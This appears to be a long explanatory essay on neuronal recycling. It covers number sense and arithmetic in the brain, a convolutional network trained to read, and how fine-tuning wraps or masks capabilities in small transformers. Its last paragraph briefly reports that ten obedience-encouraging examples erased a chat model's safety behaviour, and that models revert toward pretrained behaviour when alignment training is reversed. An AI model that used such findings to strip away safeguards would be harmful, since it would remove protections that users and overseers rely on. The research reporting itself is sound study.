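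Valério, Debray and colleagues, whose team includes Dehaene, ran a more direct test in *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* (2026) by scanning the brains of 20 adults with a scientific education. The participants saw the integers from 0 to 5 and six fractions between 1/4 and 5/2, and judged whether each number was larger or smaller than the one before. At the front of the intraparietal sulcus and in the cortex beside it, voxels that responded most to small numbers lay furthest forward, and those that responded most to larger numbers lay further back. The maps for integers and fractions matched well, with a correlation of 0.69 between the values that drew the strongest responses.

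Fractions are a cultural invention, and children find them hard, so it is surprising that they share a map with the integers. But the task required people to compare fractions with integers, which may have encouraged them to use a single scale. It also included no dots, so the map could have developed through schooling without using the same neurons as the older sense of number.

### Addition and the direction of gaze

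When the eyes jump to the right, everything in view shifts to the left relative to the gaze. The brain has to update each object's position, and circuits towards the back of the parietal lobe help to do this. In Dehaene and Cohen's account, addition and subtraction reuse these circuits to move along an internal number line.

Many adults associate numbers with space. They respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right. They also tend to overestimate sums and underestimate differences, as though they had moved too far along a mental number line. Infants and several animal species also link number with space, but in people the direction usually follows that of reading, so culture shapes at least that part of the association.

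Knops, Thirion and colleagues (2009), in *Recruitment of an area involved in eye movements during mental arithmetic*, looked for this reuse in the brain. They scanned people moving their eyes left or right and trained a classifier to distinguish the two directions using activity in the posterior superior parietal lobule, an area above the intraparietal sulcus. They then applied the classifier, without further training, to scans of the same people doing arithmetic.

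The classifier could sort additions from subtractions, whether people calculated with symbols or with sets of dots. According to Nieder, it labelled 61% of additions as rightward eye movements, but only 49% of subtractions as leftward ones, which is no better than guessing. The overlap is therefore small, and the evidence for it comes from addition.

Similar activity doesn't prove that calculation depends on the eye-movement circuit. People tend to look left when they subtract and right when they add, so as a better test, Masson and Pesenti (2023) selectively disrupted the system that prepares eye movements while people solved such problems. They concluded in *A functional role for oculomotor preparation in mental arithmetic* that this preparation plays a functional part in calculation.

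### Approximate quantity and memorized facts

Most adults remember the answer to 7 × 8 rather than working it out by moving along a number line. Discover's *A Head for Numbers* describes Monsieur N., a patient of Dehaene and Cohen's with a very large brain lesion. He could still tell which of two numbers was bigger, although he could not readily read them aloud, let alone add or multiply them. Dehaene concluded that grasping an approximate quantity and calculating exactly are separate processes that depend at least partly on different brain regions.

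Other patients suggest a division within exact arithmetic. People learn multiplication tables by heart, probably as verbal associations, whereas subtraction relies more on handling quantities. Nieder describes a patient whose dementia mainly affected the left temporal lobe and who was worse at multiplication than at subtraction. Another patient, with damage to the left parietal lobe, was worse at subtraction. Some published cases do not fit this division.

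With practice, people go from calculating the answer to an arithmetic problem to remembering it. In training experiments, brain activity shifts from a network of frontal and parietal areas towards the left angular gyrus, a region below the intraparietal sulcus that many researchers have linked to retrieving arithmetic facts. The change in behaviour is better established than where the brain stores the answers, which is now in doubt. Electrodes in patients' brains showed that the angular gyrus became less active during arithmetic, and one training study found no increase there and instead implicated the hippocampus and nearby regions.

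This affects how far the precursor can limit arithmetic. An approximate code that barely separates 56 from 57 would be useless for exact multiplication, but someone who has memorized 7 × 8 = 56 doesn't need it to give that answer. The precursor's limits should show most in estimates, comparisons and unfamiliar calculations.

People with few number words show what the approximate system can do by itself. In 2004, Pica and colleagues tested the Mundurukú of the Brazilian Amazon, whose number words go up to about five and are used partly as estimates. Participants watched animations of sets of dots joining or separating and judged the results. Nieder reports that they estimated the sums and differences of large sets about as precisely as French adults did. The French did better with small numbers, especially in subtraction, because they could calculate exactly while the Mundurukú still estimated.

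So approximate arithmetic needs neither a long list of number words nor schooling. Exact arithmetic seems to need some cultural tool, but the two groups differ in too many ways for us to identify number words as the cause.

### Whether symbols and dots share a code

If the digit 5 takes over the circuit for five objects, the digit and the objects should produce similar brain activity. Some experiments support this. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus falls when people repeatedly see the same number of dots, then recovers when they see a different number, even if it appears as a digit. A review of 52 brain-imaging studies also found that symbols and dots activate many of the same parietal and frontal areas.

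Finer measurements show much less overlap between the brain's responses to digits and to dots. *A study of notation dependence in fraction magnitude processing* summarizes a 2014 study by Bulthé and colleagues, which compared activity patterns for digits and dots at three spatial scales and found no overlap at any of them. Nieder describes recordings of single neurons in patients with epilepsy, taken from the medial temporal lobe, deep in the brain. About 16% of the neurons responded to the number of dots and a separate 3% to the values of digits. The parietal lobe may differ, since some neurons there responded to both in one patient, but one patient is too few to be sure.

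A common reply is that these studies measure the brain too late. *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment* (2025) cites brain-imaging evidence that the codes for symbols and quantities are similar early in development and diverge as people become more expert. Digits could get their meaning from the older circuit and later become independent of it through practice. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute because a lack of overlap in adults is no longer evidence against it. The best test would follow the same children from before they know any digits until they can use them fluently.

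Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, object that the approximate system is the wrong starting point because a child can't learn from it that eight is exactly one more than seven. Children first learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Around "four", they grasp that counting gives the size of any set. Carey and Barner argue that integers depend first on the brain's ability to represent sets of up to about three or four objects.

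The early link between symbols and quantities is compatible with either system. *Numerical format integration in primary school children examined with frequency-tagged electroencephalography* (2025) cites an experiment in which young children were best at matching number words to dots and worst at matching digits to words. Researchers took this to mean that children connect symbols with quantities before they connect symbols with each other. But the experiment used only the numbers from one to six, so the children could have understood many of them by tracking individual objects.

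### The link with school arithmetic, and what evolved

If arithmetic builds on the sense of number, children with a sharper sense of number might also be better at mathematics. Three meta-analyses that Nieder cites found a modest positive correlation, which weakens with age. *Challenging the neurobiological link between number sense and symbolic numerical abilities* (Wilkey and Ansari, 2020) reviews findings from cognitive neuroscience that challenge the link.

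By itself, a weak correlation would not refute recycling. Nearly every child may have a sense of number good enough to learn what digits mean, and differences in attention, memory and teaching could then account for most of the differences in their marks. A weak correlation does mean, however, that training children to compare sets of dots is unlikely to do much for their arithmetic.

The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez raises the more basic objection that evolution did not produce a capacity for number. *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (Núñez, 2017) separates evolved "quantical" cognition, such as telling a larger set from a smaller one, from numerical cognition, which is exact and symbolic. The blog post *Where do numbers come from?* (2017) quotes his distinction between a precondition and a precursor. For example, an evolved sense of balance is a precondition for snowboarding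 but not an early form of it.

In a reply in the same journal, Nieder (2017) argues that number, like language, emerges from biological systems and therefore has biological characteristics. The disagreement is partly about what "number" means. Piazza and Eger (2015), in *Neural foundations and functional specificity of number representations*, also treat number in the mathematical sense as a purely cultural object, but they accept that infants and animals perceive number automatically.

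Arithmetic could recycle a circuit that didn't evolve for number. Artificial neural networks that model the visual system develop units that respond most to a particular number, even without being trained on number, and Nieder reports that these units follow the same logarithmic pattern as real neurons. A sense of number could therefore be a by-product of vision and still be the precursor of arithmetic. But recycling does require the older circuit to shape how people handle symbols, so Núñez's objection would be much stronger if the distance and size effects with digits turned out to come entirely from associations between symbols.

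### A near precursor and a far one

Dehaene and Cohen contrast arithmetic with reading, which is further from the original function of the circuit it reuses. Number symbols extend a circuit that already represents number, making it more precise and allowing it to represent quantities such as fractions. Dehaene's *Origins of Mathematical Intuitions* (2009) describes the intraparietal system of educated adults as translating between symbols and quantities. Reading puts a circuit for recognizing visual shapes to an unrelated use, since the shape of a letter has nothing to do with its sound.

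An older ability that closely resembles a new skill should lose little when people learn that skill, because the two make similar demands. The Mundurukú results fit this, since years of arithmetic at school had not made the French adults any worse at approximate addition. Readers, however, seem to lose a little speed with mirror images. But this resemblance has not made number symbols quick to learn. Children start learning number words at about two, and most seven-year-olds still struggle with the idea that there are numbers between 1 and 2, whereas the visual response to words develops within a few months of starting school.

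The contrast also fits the meaning of digits better than it fits arithmetic as a whole. If addition borrows the circuit that updates positions during eye movements, that circuit's original function is also far from its new one, because moving the gaze is as unrelated to adding as a letter's shape is to its sound.

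## An image-recognition network taught to read

Researchers can compare an artificial network that has learned to read with a copy of the same network that has not, and they can record every unit before and after training. Neither is possible with a child's brain. In 2021 Hannagan, Agrawal, Cohen and Dehaene further trained an object-recognition network on written words to test whether it would develop something like the visual word form area (VWFA). Agrawal and Dehaene later extended the work to five languages and studied how the network encodes letter order.

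### From objects to words

Both studies used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every location in an image and so can detect a curve or an edge wherever it occurs. These networks also pool results from neighbouring locations, so units in later layers respond to more complex shapes over larger areas. Agrawal and Dehaene used CORnet-Z, whose layers are named after the primate visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT (inferior temporal cortex). The last layer before the output, avgIT, averages each of IT's 512 features over the whole image.

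The researchers first trained five networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They then added an output unit for each of 1,000 words and trained all the layers on the photographs together with 1.3 million images of words. The words varied in size, position, font and (in French and English) case, and the test images used fonts absent from the training images.

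After this training, the networks identified 88.2% of the French test images. Accuracy in the other languages ranged from 87.5% for English to 95.5% for Telugu. Accuracy on photographs fell from 36.8% to 36.4%, a drop no larger than the paper's ±0.4-point margin for the second figure. The networks probably scored so much higher on words because words on a plain background vary much less than photographs do.

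To look for a counterpart of the VWFA, Agrawal and Dehaene counted the units in the avgIT layer whose response to words exceeded their response to faces, houses, bodies and tools by three standard deviations. Networks trained only on photographs had 4.2 of these units on average. Networks that had learned words had 40 to 100, roughly 8% to 20% of the layer. In the 2021 study, according to CEA, disabling the word-selective units caused a deficit specific to reading, much like the one Déjerine's patient had after brain damage.

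Learning words changed earlier layers too. From V4 onwards, the activity patterns for different pairs of letters became more distinct than in networks trained only on objects. So the network did more than attach new labels to its existing features, although the recordings from untrained macaques suggest that much of reading could work that way.

### How the network codes the order of letters

FORM and FROM contain the same letters, so a network that tells them apart must register letter order. Convolution and pooling don't do this by themselves, because they tend to produce units that respond to an R anywhere in the image. Agrawal and Dehaene propose that the network measures a letter's position from the blank space at either end of the word. They call a unit that responds to a letter beside a blank a "space bigram" because it detects a pair of characters, one of them a space.

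They tested each word-selective unit in the French network with strings such as *oxxx* and *xoxx*, where *o* is the letter the unit responded to most and *x* is the letter it responded to least. The *o* could be in any of four positions in the string, and the string could be in any of five positions in the image. A unit tied to a location in the image responds whenever the *o* falls on that spot, while a unit tied to letter order responds whenever the *o* is, say, first, wherever the string appears.

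| Layer | Word-selective units | Share of these tied to a location in the image | Share of these tied to a place in the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.02% | 100% | none |
| V2 | 0.6% | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| V4 | 1.76% | 56% | 11.8% |
| IT | 3.61% | 20.8% | 37.3% |
| avgIT | 13.6% | 3.4% | 83.1% |

The remaining units responded to a letter wherever it was or had mixed patterns.

A second test put blanks between the letters, as in *x o x*. Units in V2 and V4 that had seemed to prefer the first letter of a word now also responded to a middle letter if it had a blank on the correct side. Units in IT still preferred the first letter of the whole string. The earlier layers were therefore detecting blanks, and true coding of letter order began only in IT.

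From the units' responses and the weights of their connections, Agrawal and Dehaene reconstructed how the code develops:

1. Some V1 filters respond to fine detail, such as the strokes of a letter, and others to coarse patterns, such as the boundary between a word and the empty background.
2. In V2, units that depend mainly on the fine filters respond to particular letter shapes at particular locations. Units that depend mainly on the coarse filters become space bigrams, which respond to a wider range of letters next to a blank.
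3. V4 contains both types of unit, but they cover larger areas of the image.
4. An IT unit combines them. One that prefers G in first position receives input from V4 units that respond to G anywhere in their area, and from V4 units that respond to several round letters, including G and O, when there is a blank to the left. Inhibition from units that prefer other letters makes it more selective.
5. An IT unit that prefers a middle position receives excitation from letter detectors and inhibition from space bigrams. The inhibition reduces its response when the letter is at either end of the word.
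6. Averaging in avgIT discards most of the information about where the word was in the image and keeps the letter's place in the word.

The code distinguishes FORM from FROM because an O in second place activates different units than an R in second place. The code is less precise in the middle of a word than near the ends, which may be why people can read words whose middle letters are jumbled.

The reconstruction is detailed, but it is based on a few example units and on correlations between responses and weights. A more direct test would be to silence the space bigrams and check whether the units in IT lose their preference for a position.

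Agrawal's *Distilling the neural code of invariant visual word recognition* describes recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques that trained on letter strings for five days. Most of the coding was tied to location in the visual field, but some neurons coded a letter's place in the string. In the network's IT layer, more units were tied to place in the word than to location in the visual field. Five days may be too short for the code to develop fully, or the brain may solve the problem differently.

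Evidence from human readers is also mixed. In a priming experiment, a string of letters flashes before a word, and people recognize the word faster if the string resembles it. *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account* (Yin, Biscione and Bowers, 2023) compared networks with data from over 900 people on 28 kinds of altered string. The networks had learned to recognize objects first and then 1,000 words. The convolutional networks' similarity scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.71 with human priming, as high as or higher than that of theories designed to explain priming. The correlation was much lower for networks trained only on objects.

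However, the outer letters had no special importance in the human data. A string with a wrong first or last letter sped people up by about 29 milliseconds, compared with 23 for a wrong middle letter. Most of the networks also gave little extra weight to the outer letters. A network can use the ends of a word to measure position without relying more on the letters there, so this result is consistent with the space-bigram account but doesn't specifically support it.

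### Untaught scripts and two scripts at once

Learning one script also gave the networks more units selective for other scripts than the object-only networks had, though far fewer than for the script they had learned. The English network had more units selective for Malayalam than for Chinese, presumably because English and Malayalam both have rounded letters. A few units (three in the French network and ten in the English one) preferred an unfamiliar script and did not meet the threshold for the familiar one.

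Agrawal and Dehaene also trained networks on two languages at once. In the English and French network, practically every unit selective for one language was also selective for the other. In the English and Chinese network, 75% of the units selective for Chinese also responded to English, and 84% of those selective for English also responded to Chinese. Brain scans of bilingual readers show a similar difference. People who read English and Chinese have some patches of cortex specialized for one language, while those who read English and French do not.

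These networks learned both languages together, so they don't show that a first script becomes the precursor of a second. Testing that would require training a network on English, then adding Chinese and tracking the same units. The number of word-selective units is also hard to compare between networks, because each bilingual network learned only 500 words per language to keep the total at 1,000.

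### How far this counts as recycling

The training design made a small loss in object recognition likely, so the tiny loss is weaker evidence than it seems that a network can learn to read without damaging its older function. Photographs remained half of the training material, so any change that made the network worse at recognizing objects also increased its training error. Words had their own output units, so no object category lost one.

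Without such rehearsal, a network can lose an earlier ability when it trains on a new task, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Children keep looking at objects while they learn to read, so mixing objects and words in training is a reasonable model of schooling, but it is a poor guide to fine-tuning on new material alone. Yin and colleagues stopped object training before they taught their networks words, but they also replaced the output layer and measured only how the networks processed words.

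Agrawal and Dehaene say in their results section that the object-only networks trained for as long as the ones that learned words. If so, the new word-selective units came from learning words and not from extra training. The methods section is less clear, since it describes the object-only network as the one that existed before the second phase. It seems unlikely that more photographs alone would have raised the number of word-selective units tenfold, but extra training could more easily explain the smaller differences between the networks.

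The experiment also leaves out one of the main limits that readers are thought to inherit, the tendency to treat an object and its mirror image as the same. Flipping training photographs left to right, as developers often do, encourages this tendency in a network. Agrawal and Dehaene didn't flip theirs, because flipping the word images too would have produced mirror writing. Their networks therefore had less of the tendency, which children must overcome to tell *b* from *d*.

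The network also doesn't explain why the VWFA develops in the same place in different people. Unlike cortex, CORnet-Z's avgIT layer has no neighbouring regions, and each of its units connects to every output. The 2021 study came closer to an explanation by comparing a fully connected network with one in which only some units connected to the word outputs, to imitate a region with existing links to language areas. According to CEA, the second version reproduced the VWFA's properties particularly well. But the researchers chose which units had those connections, so the location was built into the model rather than predicted by it.

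Agrawal and Dehaene counted word-selective units in different networks but did not report what each unit had responded to before the network learned words. Comparing each unit's preferences before and after is one of the most useful analyses still missing, because it would show whether words take over units that preferred some other category or units with no strong preference. Researchers disagree about which of these happens in children.

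### Networks that start with words

Agrawal and Dehaene do not report a control network that learned words from random weights. If existing object circuits shape how a network reads, such a network should turn out differently, perhaps by learning more slowly or coding letters in another way. If it developed the same space bigrams just as quickly, the code would be a product of the network's design and the task, and earlier training on objects would explain little.

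Van Vliet, Rinkinen and colleagues (2025) describe the nearest equivalent in *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses*. They trained networks on Finnish words and compared the activity in each layer with three responses in readers' brains: an early one to visual detail, a later one to letters and a third to word-like strings. Learning objects first mainly made training on words faster, as networks that had done so needed fewer passes through the data to exceed 99% accuracy. Networks that started from random weights could still reproduce all three brain responses, although the best model overall had learned objects first.

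Earlier work also shows that object training isn't necessary for recognizing words. In *Modeling the Visual Word Form Area Using a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Wiraatmadja and Cottrell (2016) trained a small network from scratch on 899 words, and it reached 98.5% accuracy. They had found that AlexNet, an object-recognition network, worked badly for words, and suggested that its features were too specialized for objects. Yet Yin and colleagues later reached 99.3% by further training a version of AlexNet that had already learned to recognize objects.

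The evidence of inheritance is better for single letters. In *General object-based features account for letter perception*, Janini, Hamblin and colleagues (2022) trained one AlexNet on objects, another on letters from scratch, and a third on objects and then on objects and letters together. They measured how similarly each network responded to different letters, then compared these patterns of similarity between networks. In the last two layers they examined, the letters-only network's patterns had correlations of 0.36 and 0.30 with the object network's, compared with 0.68 and 0.57 for the network that started with objects. Some of this extra resemblance must come from the continued object training, but it is what we would expect if the earlier skill constrains the later one.

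Janini and colleagues also measured which letters people find similar, for example by timing how quickly they spotted an odd letter among five copies of another. The object network's features matched these similarities best, and further training on letters never improved the match. Janini and colleagues conclude that people probably recognize letters with general visual features that reading leaves almost unchanged. Agrawal and Dehaene's networks support a weaker claim, since learning words changed them from V4 onwards. Both results may hold if people need new features to read the order of letters but not to recognize single letters.

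Two models with no training on objects coded letter order in some of the same ways. Di Bono and Zorzi (2013), in *Deep generative learning of location-invariant visual word recognition*, trained a network only on three-letter strings. In its deepest layer, the activity for a whole word was more similar to that for its two outer letters than to that for two neighbouring letters. They found no evidence of units that coded pairs of letters. Hannagan and Grainger (2013), in *The Lazy Visual Word Form Area*, found that a simple network trained on words keeps some information about where a word appeared, as the VWFA does. So neither the special status of word edges nor the leftover information about location is good evidence that reading inherited it from object recognition.

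Di Bono and Zorzi's network, however, received letters already sorted into slots, so it never had to separate a letter from the background, the step where space bigrams arise. No one yet knows whether space bigrams depend on earlier object training. Repeating Agrawal and Dehaene's word training from random weights would test this with fairly little computation.

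## Small transformers whose circuits are known in advance

To tell whether a network has recycled a circuit, it helps to know exactly what the circuit did before. Agrawal and Dehaene did not report this for the units that came to prefer words. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) knew it in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* because they built a circuit into a small transformer before fine-tuning it on another task. They also trained transformers on an artificial language and on children's stories. The idea of a wrapper comes from these experiments. In many of them, the old capability disappeared from the output but remained inside the network.

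### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

Jain and colleagues divide each input into a part that identifies the task, such as "count *a*", and a part that contains the data, such as a string of letters. They define a capability as a function f from the data to an answer. A network has the capability if, whenever the input identifies that task, a linear readout at some layer gives f(data). The definition applies only to a stated range of inputs. An 8-bit adder, for example, can add only numbers that fit in eight bits.

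Suppose fine-tuning can adapt f to a new task by adding a function g, so that the network computes g(f(data)) and gets every fine-tuning example right. Then f is strongly relevant to the task if g(f(data)) is also right for every other input the task could include, and only weakly relevant if it is wrong for some of them.

Jain and colleagues give the example of a network that has to continue a film review in the same tone. The ability to recognize sentiment is strongly relevant to this task, while spotting words such as "not" is weakly relevant, because these words are common in negative reviews but may also appear in favourable ones, as in "definitely not bad".

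When the pretrained network had only a weakly relevant capability, Jain and colleagues could often trace g to particular neurons or layers in the second half of the network. In these cases they call g a wrapper. If deleting the wrapper, or training the network to forget it, restores the old performance, they say the capability has been revived.

### Counting *b* by counting *a*

Suppose a network can count the letter *a*, and developers fine-tune it to count *b* on strings that always contain exactly one more *b* than *a*. The network can get the right answer on these strings by counting the *a*s and adding one. On a string with seven *a*s and three *b*s, however, this method gives 8 instead of 3. Counting *a* is therefore only weakly relevant to counting *b*.

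Jain and colleagues first tried this with Tracr, a software library that converts a program into the weights of a transformer. They compiled a program for counting *a* and fine-tuned the result to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by a fixed number. The researchers also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The table shows how often the fine-tuned network counted *b* correctly.

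| Learning rate | Fixed difference in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on strings with the difference | Accuracy on strings without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Always | 94.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.001 | Never | 1.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.01 | Always | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | Never | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | Always | 100% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | Never | 100% | 100% |

The network learned the shortcut at all three rates but learned to count *b* properly only at the two higher ones. It made a small adjustment to an existing capability more easily than it learned a new capability.

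A compiled circuit is unusually tidy, so the team also trained networks of about 3 million parameters on strings of *a*, *b* and *c* from an artificial grammar. Counting letters was one of five types of task in pretraining. When 99.9% of the counting prompts asked about *a* and 0.1% about *b*, the pretrained network counted *b* correctly only 27.1% of the time. The team then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps at a medium learning rate on strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. Afterwards, it scored 100% on strings with that difference and 0% on strings without it.

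When pretraining had asked about *b* in 30% of the counting prompts, the network already counted *b* with 99.9% accuracy, so it had a strongly relevant capability. Fine-tuning could still teach it the shortcut. Its accuracy on strings without the fixed difference fell to 19.6% if every fine-tuning string had that difference, but stayed at 100% if a fifth of them lacked it.

### Looking for the old count

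If fine-tuning only added a wrapper, deleting the wrapper should restore the network's ability to do the old task. Jain and colleagues used the gradient of the loss on counting *a* to choose which neurons to delete. Setting a weight w to zero changes this loss by approximately −w × gradient, so removing the weights with the largest product of w and gradient should reduce the loss most. In networks fine-tuned at the small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons chosen this way restored the ability to count *a* and lowered accuracy on the new task.

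This is good evidence of masking, because deleting a few neurons can remove an obstacle but is very unlikely to create a counting circuit. In the compiled network, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on *a* by over 60%, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained the misleading difference. The pruned network still gave a variety of answers, so it was not just repeating one common number. But the method uses examples of the old task to choose what to delete. The result shows that a small repair exists, but not that fine-tuning changed only those neurons.

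Linear probes gave similar results. In most of the fine-tuned networks, a probe could recover the number of *a*s from the activations about as well as in the pretrained network, and at similar layers. Its accuracy dropped when the network had only a weakly relevant capability and the team used the larger of the two learning rates compared.

The team also tried to remove the capability by training networks to give the number of *b*s when prompted for the number of *a*s. Probes could still find the number of *a*s, and the networks relearned the correct answer faster than networks that started from random weights.

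### How much faster the networks relearned

For the main relearning test, Jain and colleagues took networks they had fine-tuned for 10,000 steps to count *b* and retrained them to count *a*. The baseline was a network that had learned to count *b* in pretraining and was then trained to count *a*. This comparison is demanding because the baseline network could already count a letter.

The baseline took about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy. Networks with a strongly relevant capability were performing well after 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weakly relevant one needed about 3,000. The share of steps saved is:

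saving = 1 − (steps to relearn ÷ steps for the baseline)

Relearning was therefore 4.5 to 45 times as fast as the baseline with a strongly relevant capability, and 1.5 times as fast with a weakly relevant one.

These figures probably understate the saving. The team deliberately used a lower learning rate for relearning than for fine-tuning, so each step could change the weights only slightly. The baseline reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of the two rates tested. If it had also trained at the lower rate, it would have fallen further behind.

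Even so, a saving of a third is modest, and a partly damaged circuit could also produce it. For weakly relevant capabilities, the pruning results are better evidence that the old circuit survived.

### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated the probing and relearning tests on language models with 91 million parameters. They pretrained them on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by AI and labelled with features such as a plot twist or foreshadowing. They then fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop them writing twists. All three methods removed stories with twists from the training data. One did only this, another also added a request for a twist to the prompts of stories that had none, and the last also relabelled foreshadowing as a twist.

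Next, they trained the models on stories with twists again. The control was a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining and was now learning to write them. A classifier with 92% accuracy judged whether each new story contained a twist. These are the results at the higher of the two fine-tuning learning rates:

| Model | Twists before relearning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
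|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories removed | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Removed, with false requests for twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Removed, with foreshadowing relabelled | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control that never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Removing the twist stories had not suppressed twists very well, so that model started with a higher twist rate. The fairest comparison is between the model trained with false requests and the control, since both began at 12%. After 30 steps, the former wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The results are noisy. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

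The control eventually wrote twists about as often as the fine-tuned models, but it remained worse at predicting the text of stories that had them. The fine-tuned models' loss on those stories fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes also showed that the fine-tuned models had kept nearly all the information about whether a story contained a twist, especially at the lower learning rate. Fine-tuning seems to have left most of the capability in place.

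### Where the wrapper account fails

A high learning rate can destroy the old circuit. Jain and colleagues could revive the compiled network's ability to count *a* after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01, even with very small relearning steps, but they could not revive it after fine-tuning at 0.1. The networks trained on the artificial grammar were more robust, and relearning still worked after fine-tuning at the highest rate the team tried on them.

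In another compiled network, higher learning rates damaged a circuit that fine-tuning could have reused. The network found the fifth-largest letter in a list by sorting the letters in an early layer and reading off the fifth in a later one. The team fine-tuned it to find a letter of a different rank, which requires changing only the reading step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the network kept its sorting circuit and reached 91.1% accuracy. Fine-tuning at higher rates damaged the circuit, and accuracy was only 28.5% at 0.001 and 52.6% at 0.01. At 0.1, the network reached 99.3% even though the circuit was damaged, so it must have learned another solution.

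Whether the wrapper account holds also depends on the data. When the number of *b*s had no fixed relation to the number of *a*s, adding 1 no longer worked. At the medium rate, the trained network with little experience of *b* learned to count *b* with 99.8% accuracy, and pruning did not reveal a wrapper. At the smallest rate, pruning revealed one, but the network counted *b* correctly only about half the time.

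If the pretrained network has no relevant capability, fine-tuning cannot work by adding a wrapper around one. Jain and colleagues think large models are unlikely to lack such a capability, because their pretraining covers so much. But *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a simple network, fine-tuning can also add features missing from pretraining without relearning the rest.

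### A changed estimate of the task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed a related explanation for forgetting in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). A prompt rarely determines completely which task the user wants, so a model's answer depends on an implicit estimate of the task as well as on its ability to do it. One way to write this is:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task)

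The sum is over all the tasks the prompt could mean. Suppose a prompt contains two *a*s, three *b*s and an instruction to count one letter, but doesn't specify which. If fine-tuning reduces the probability of "count *a*" from 90% to 5%, the model will nearly always answer 3. It will seem to have lost the ability to count *a*s, although that ability has not changed.

*Training Prompt Matters* (2026) cites Kotha and colleagues and later studies as evidence that fine-tuning mainly changes which ability an input activates. If so, a prompt that makes the old task clearer should bring the old answer back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha and colleagues for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

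A wrapper changes the result of a capability, whereas in this account the change comes earlier, when the network selects the task. Jain and colleagues found evidence for both in one experiment. They pretrained a network with three symbols that all meant "count". One appeared with every letter and the other two only with *a*. They then fine-tuned the network to count *b* using the first symbol. When asked to count *a* with that symbol, the network failed. With either of the other two, it counted *a* perfectly, as long as pretraining had included enough prompts about *b*.

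The other symbols worked, which supports the idea that fine-tuning changed how the network selects the task. However, a probe found the number of *a*s in the middle layers even when the network failed. Unless the network computes this number regardless of the prompt, something in the later layers must have kept it from reaching the output.

### Later tests and larger models

The closest later test suggests that the wrapper account describes an early stage of fine-tuning. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers with 12.6 million parameters on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing text with the deleted rules, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in a prompt only after orders of magnitude more training.

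The two changes depended differently on the learning rate η. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common optimizer that changes each weight by roughly η per step. If the updates consistently push a weight in one direction, it moves about ηt in t steps, so moving a distance d takes about d/η steps. If their direction varies at random, the weight moves only about η√t, so the same distance takes about (d/η)² steps. The number of steps needed to lose the old behaviour scaled as 1/η, as in the first case, and the number needed to lose the internal representations scaled as 1/η², as in the second.

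Under these rules, raising the learning rate tenfold suppresses the behaviour 10 times sooner but destroys the representations 100 times sooner. This could help explain why Jain and colleagues found wrappers more often at low learning rates, although they did not use Adam for the compiled networks.

Luo and colleagues also found that relearning became slower even while probes could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly, because training had to undo a growing bias against using them. The simplest rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from random weights. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that a mechanism is gone, although fast relearning is evidence that it survived.

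This problem may also arise in larger models. In *DETER* (2026), researchers suppressed a model's knowledge of biomedical text during pretraining. At about 1 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to reach normal performance on that text as a model trained without it. By the relearning test alone, the suppressed model would seem to know less than one that had never seen the text.

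Evidence for two stages outside artificial grammars is still limited. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on mixed English and French, then fine-tuned it on English. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. If they resumed training on both languages before that point, it recovered its French immediately. They saw a similar separation between the stages in code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but only in some cases.

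Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used facts about invented people, which made fast relearning easier to interpret. They trained a model to answer questions about 100,000 people and then about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained it briefly on half of the original people and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100%, or 96% when they let it finish learning about the new people before retraining it. Since nobody could infer one invented person's birthday from another's, the model must have retained the facts.

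Their results for a larger model are harder to interpret. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that encouraged total obedience reduced its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals raised it to about 99%. But they had no control model without the original safety training, so refusing might simply be easy to learn from ten examples. The same problem affects the claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models return quickly to their pretrained behaviour when developers reverse the later training. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), this effect is stronger in larger models.

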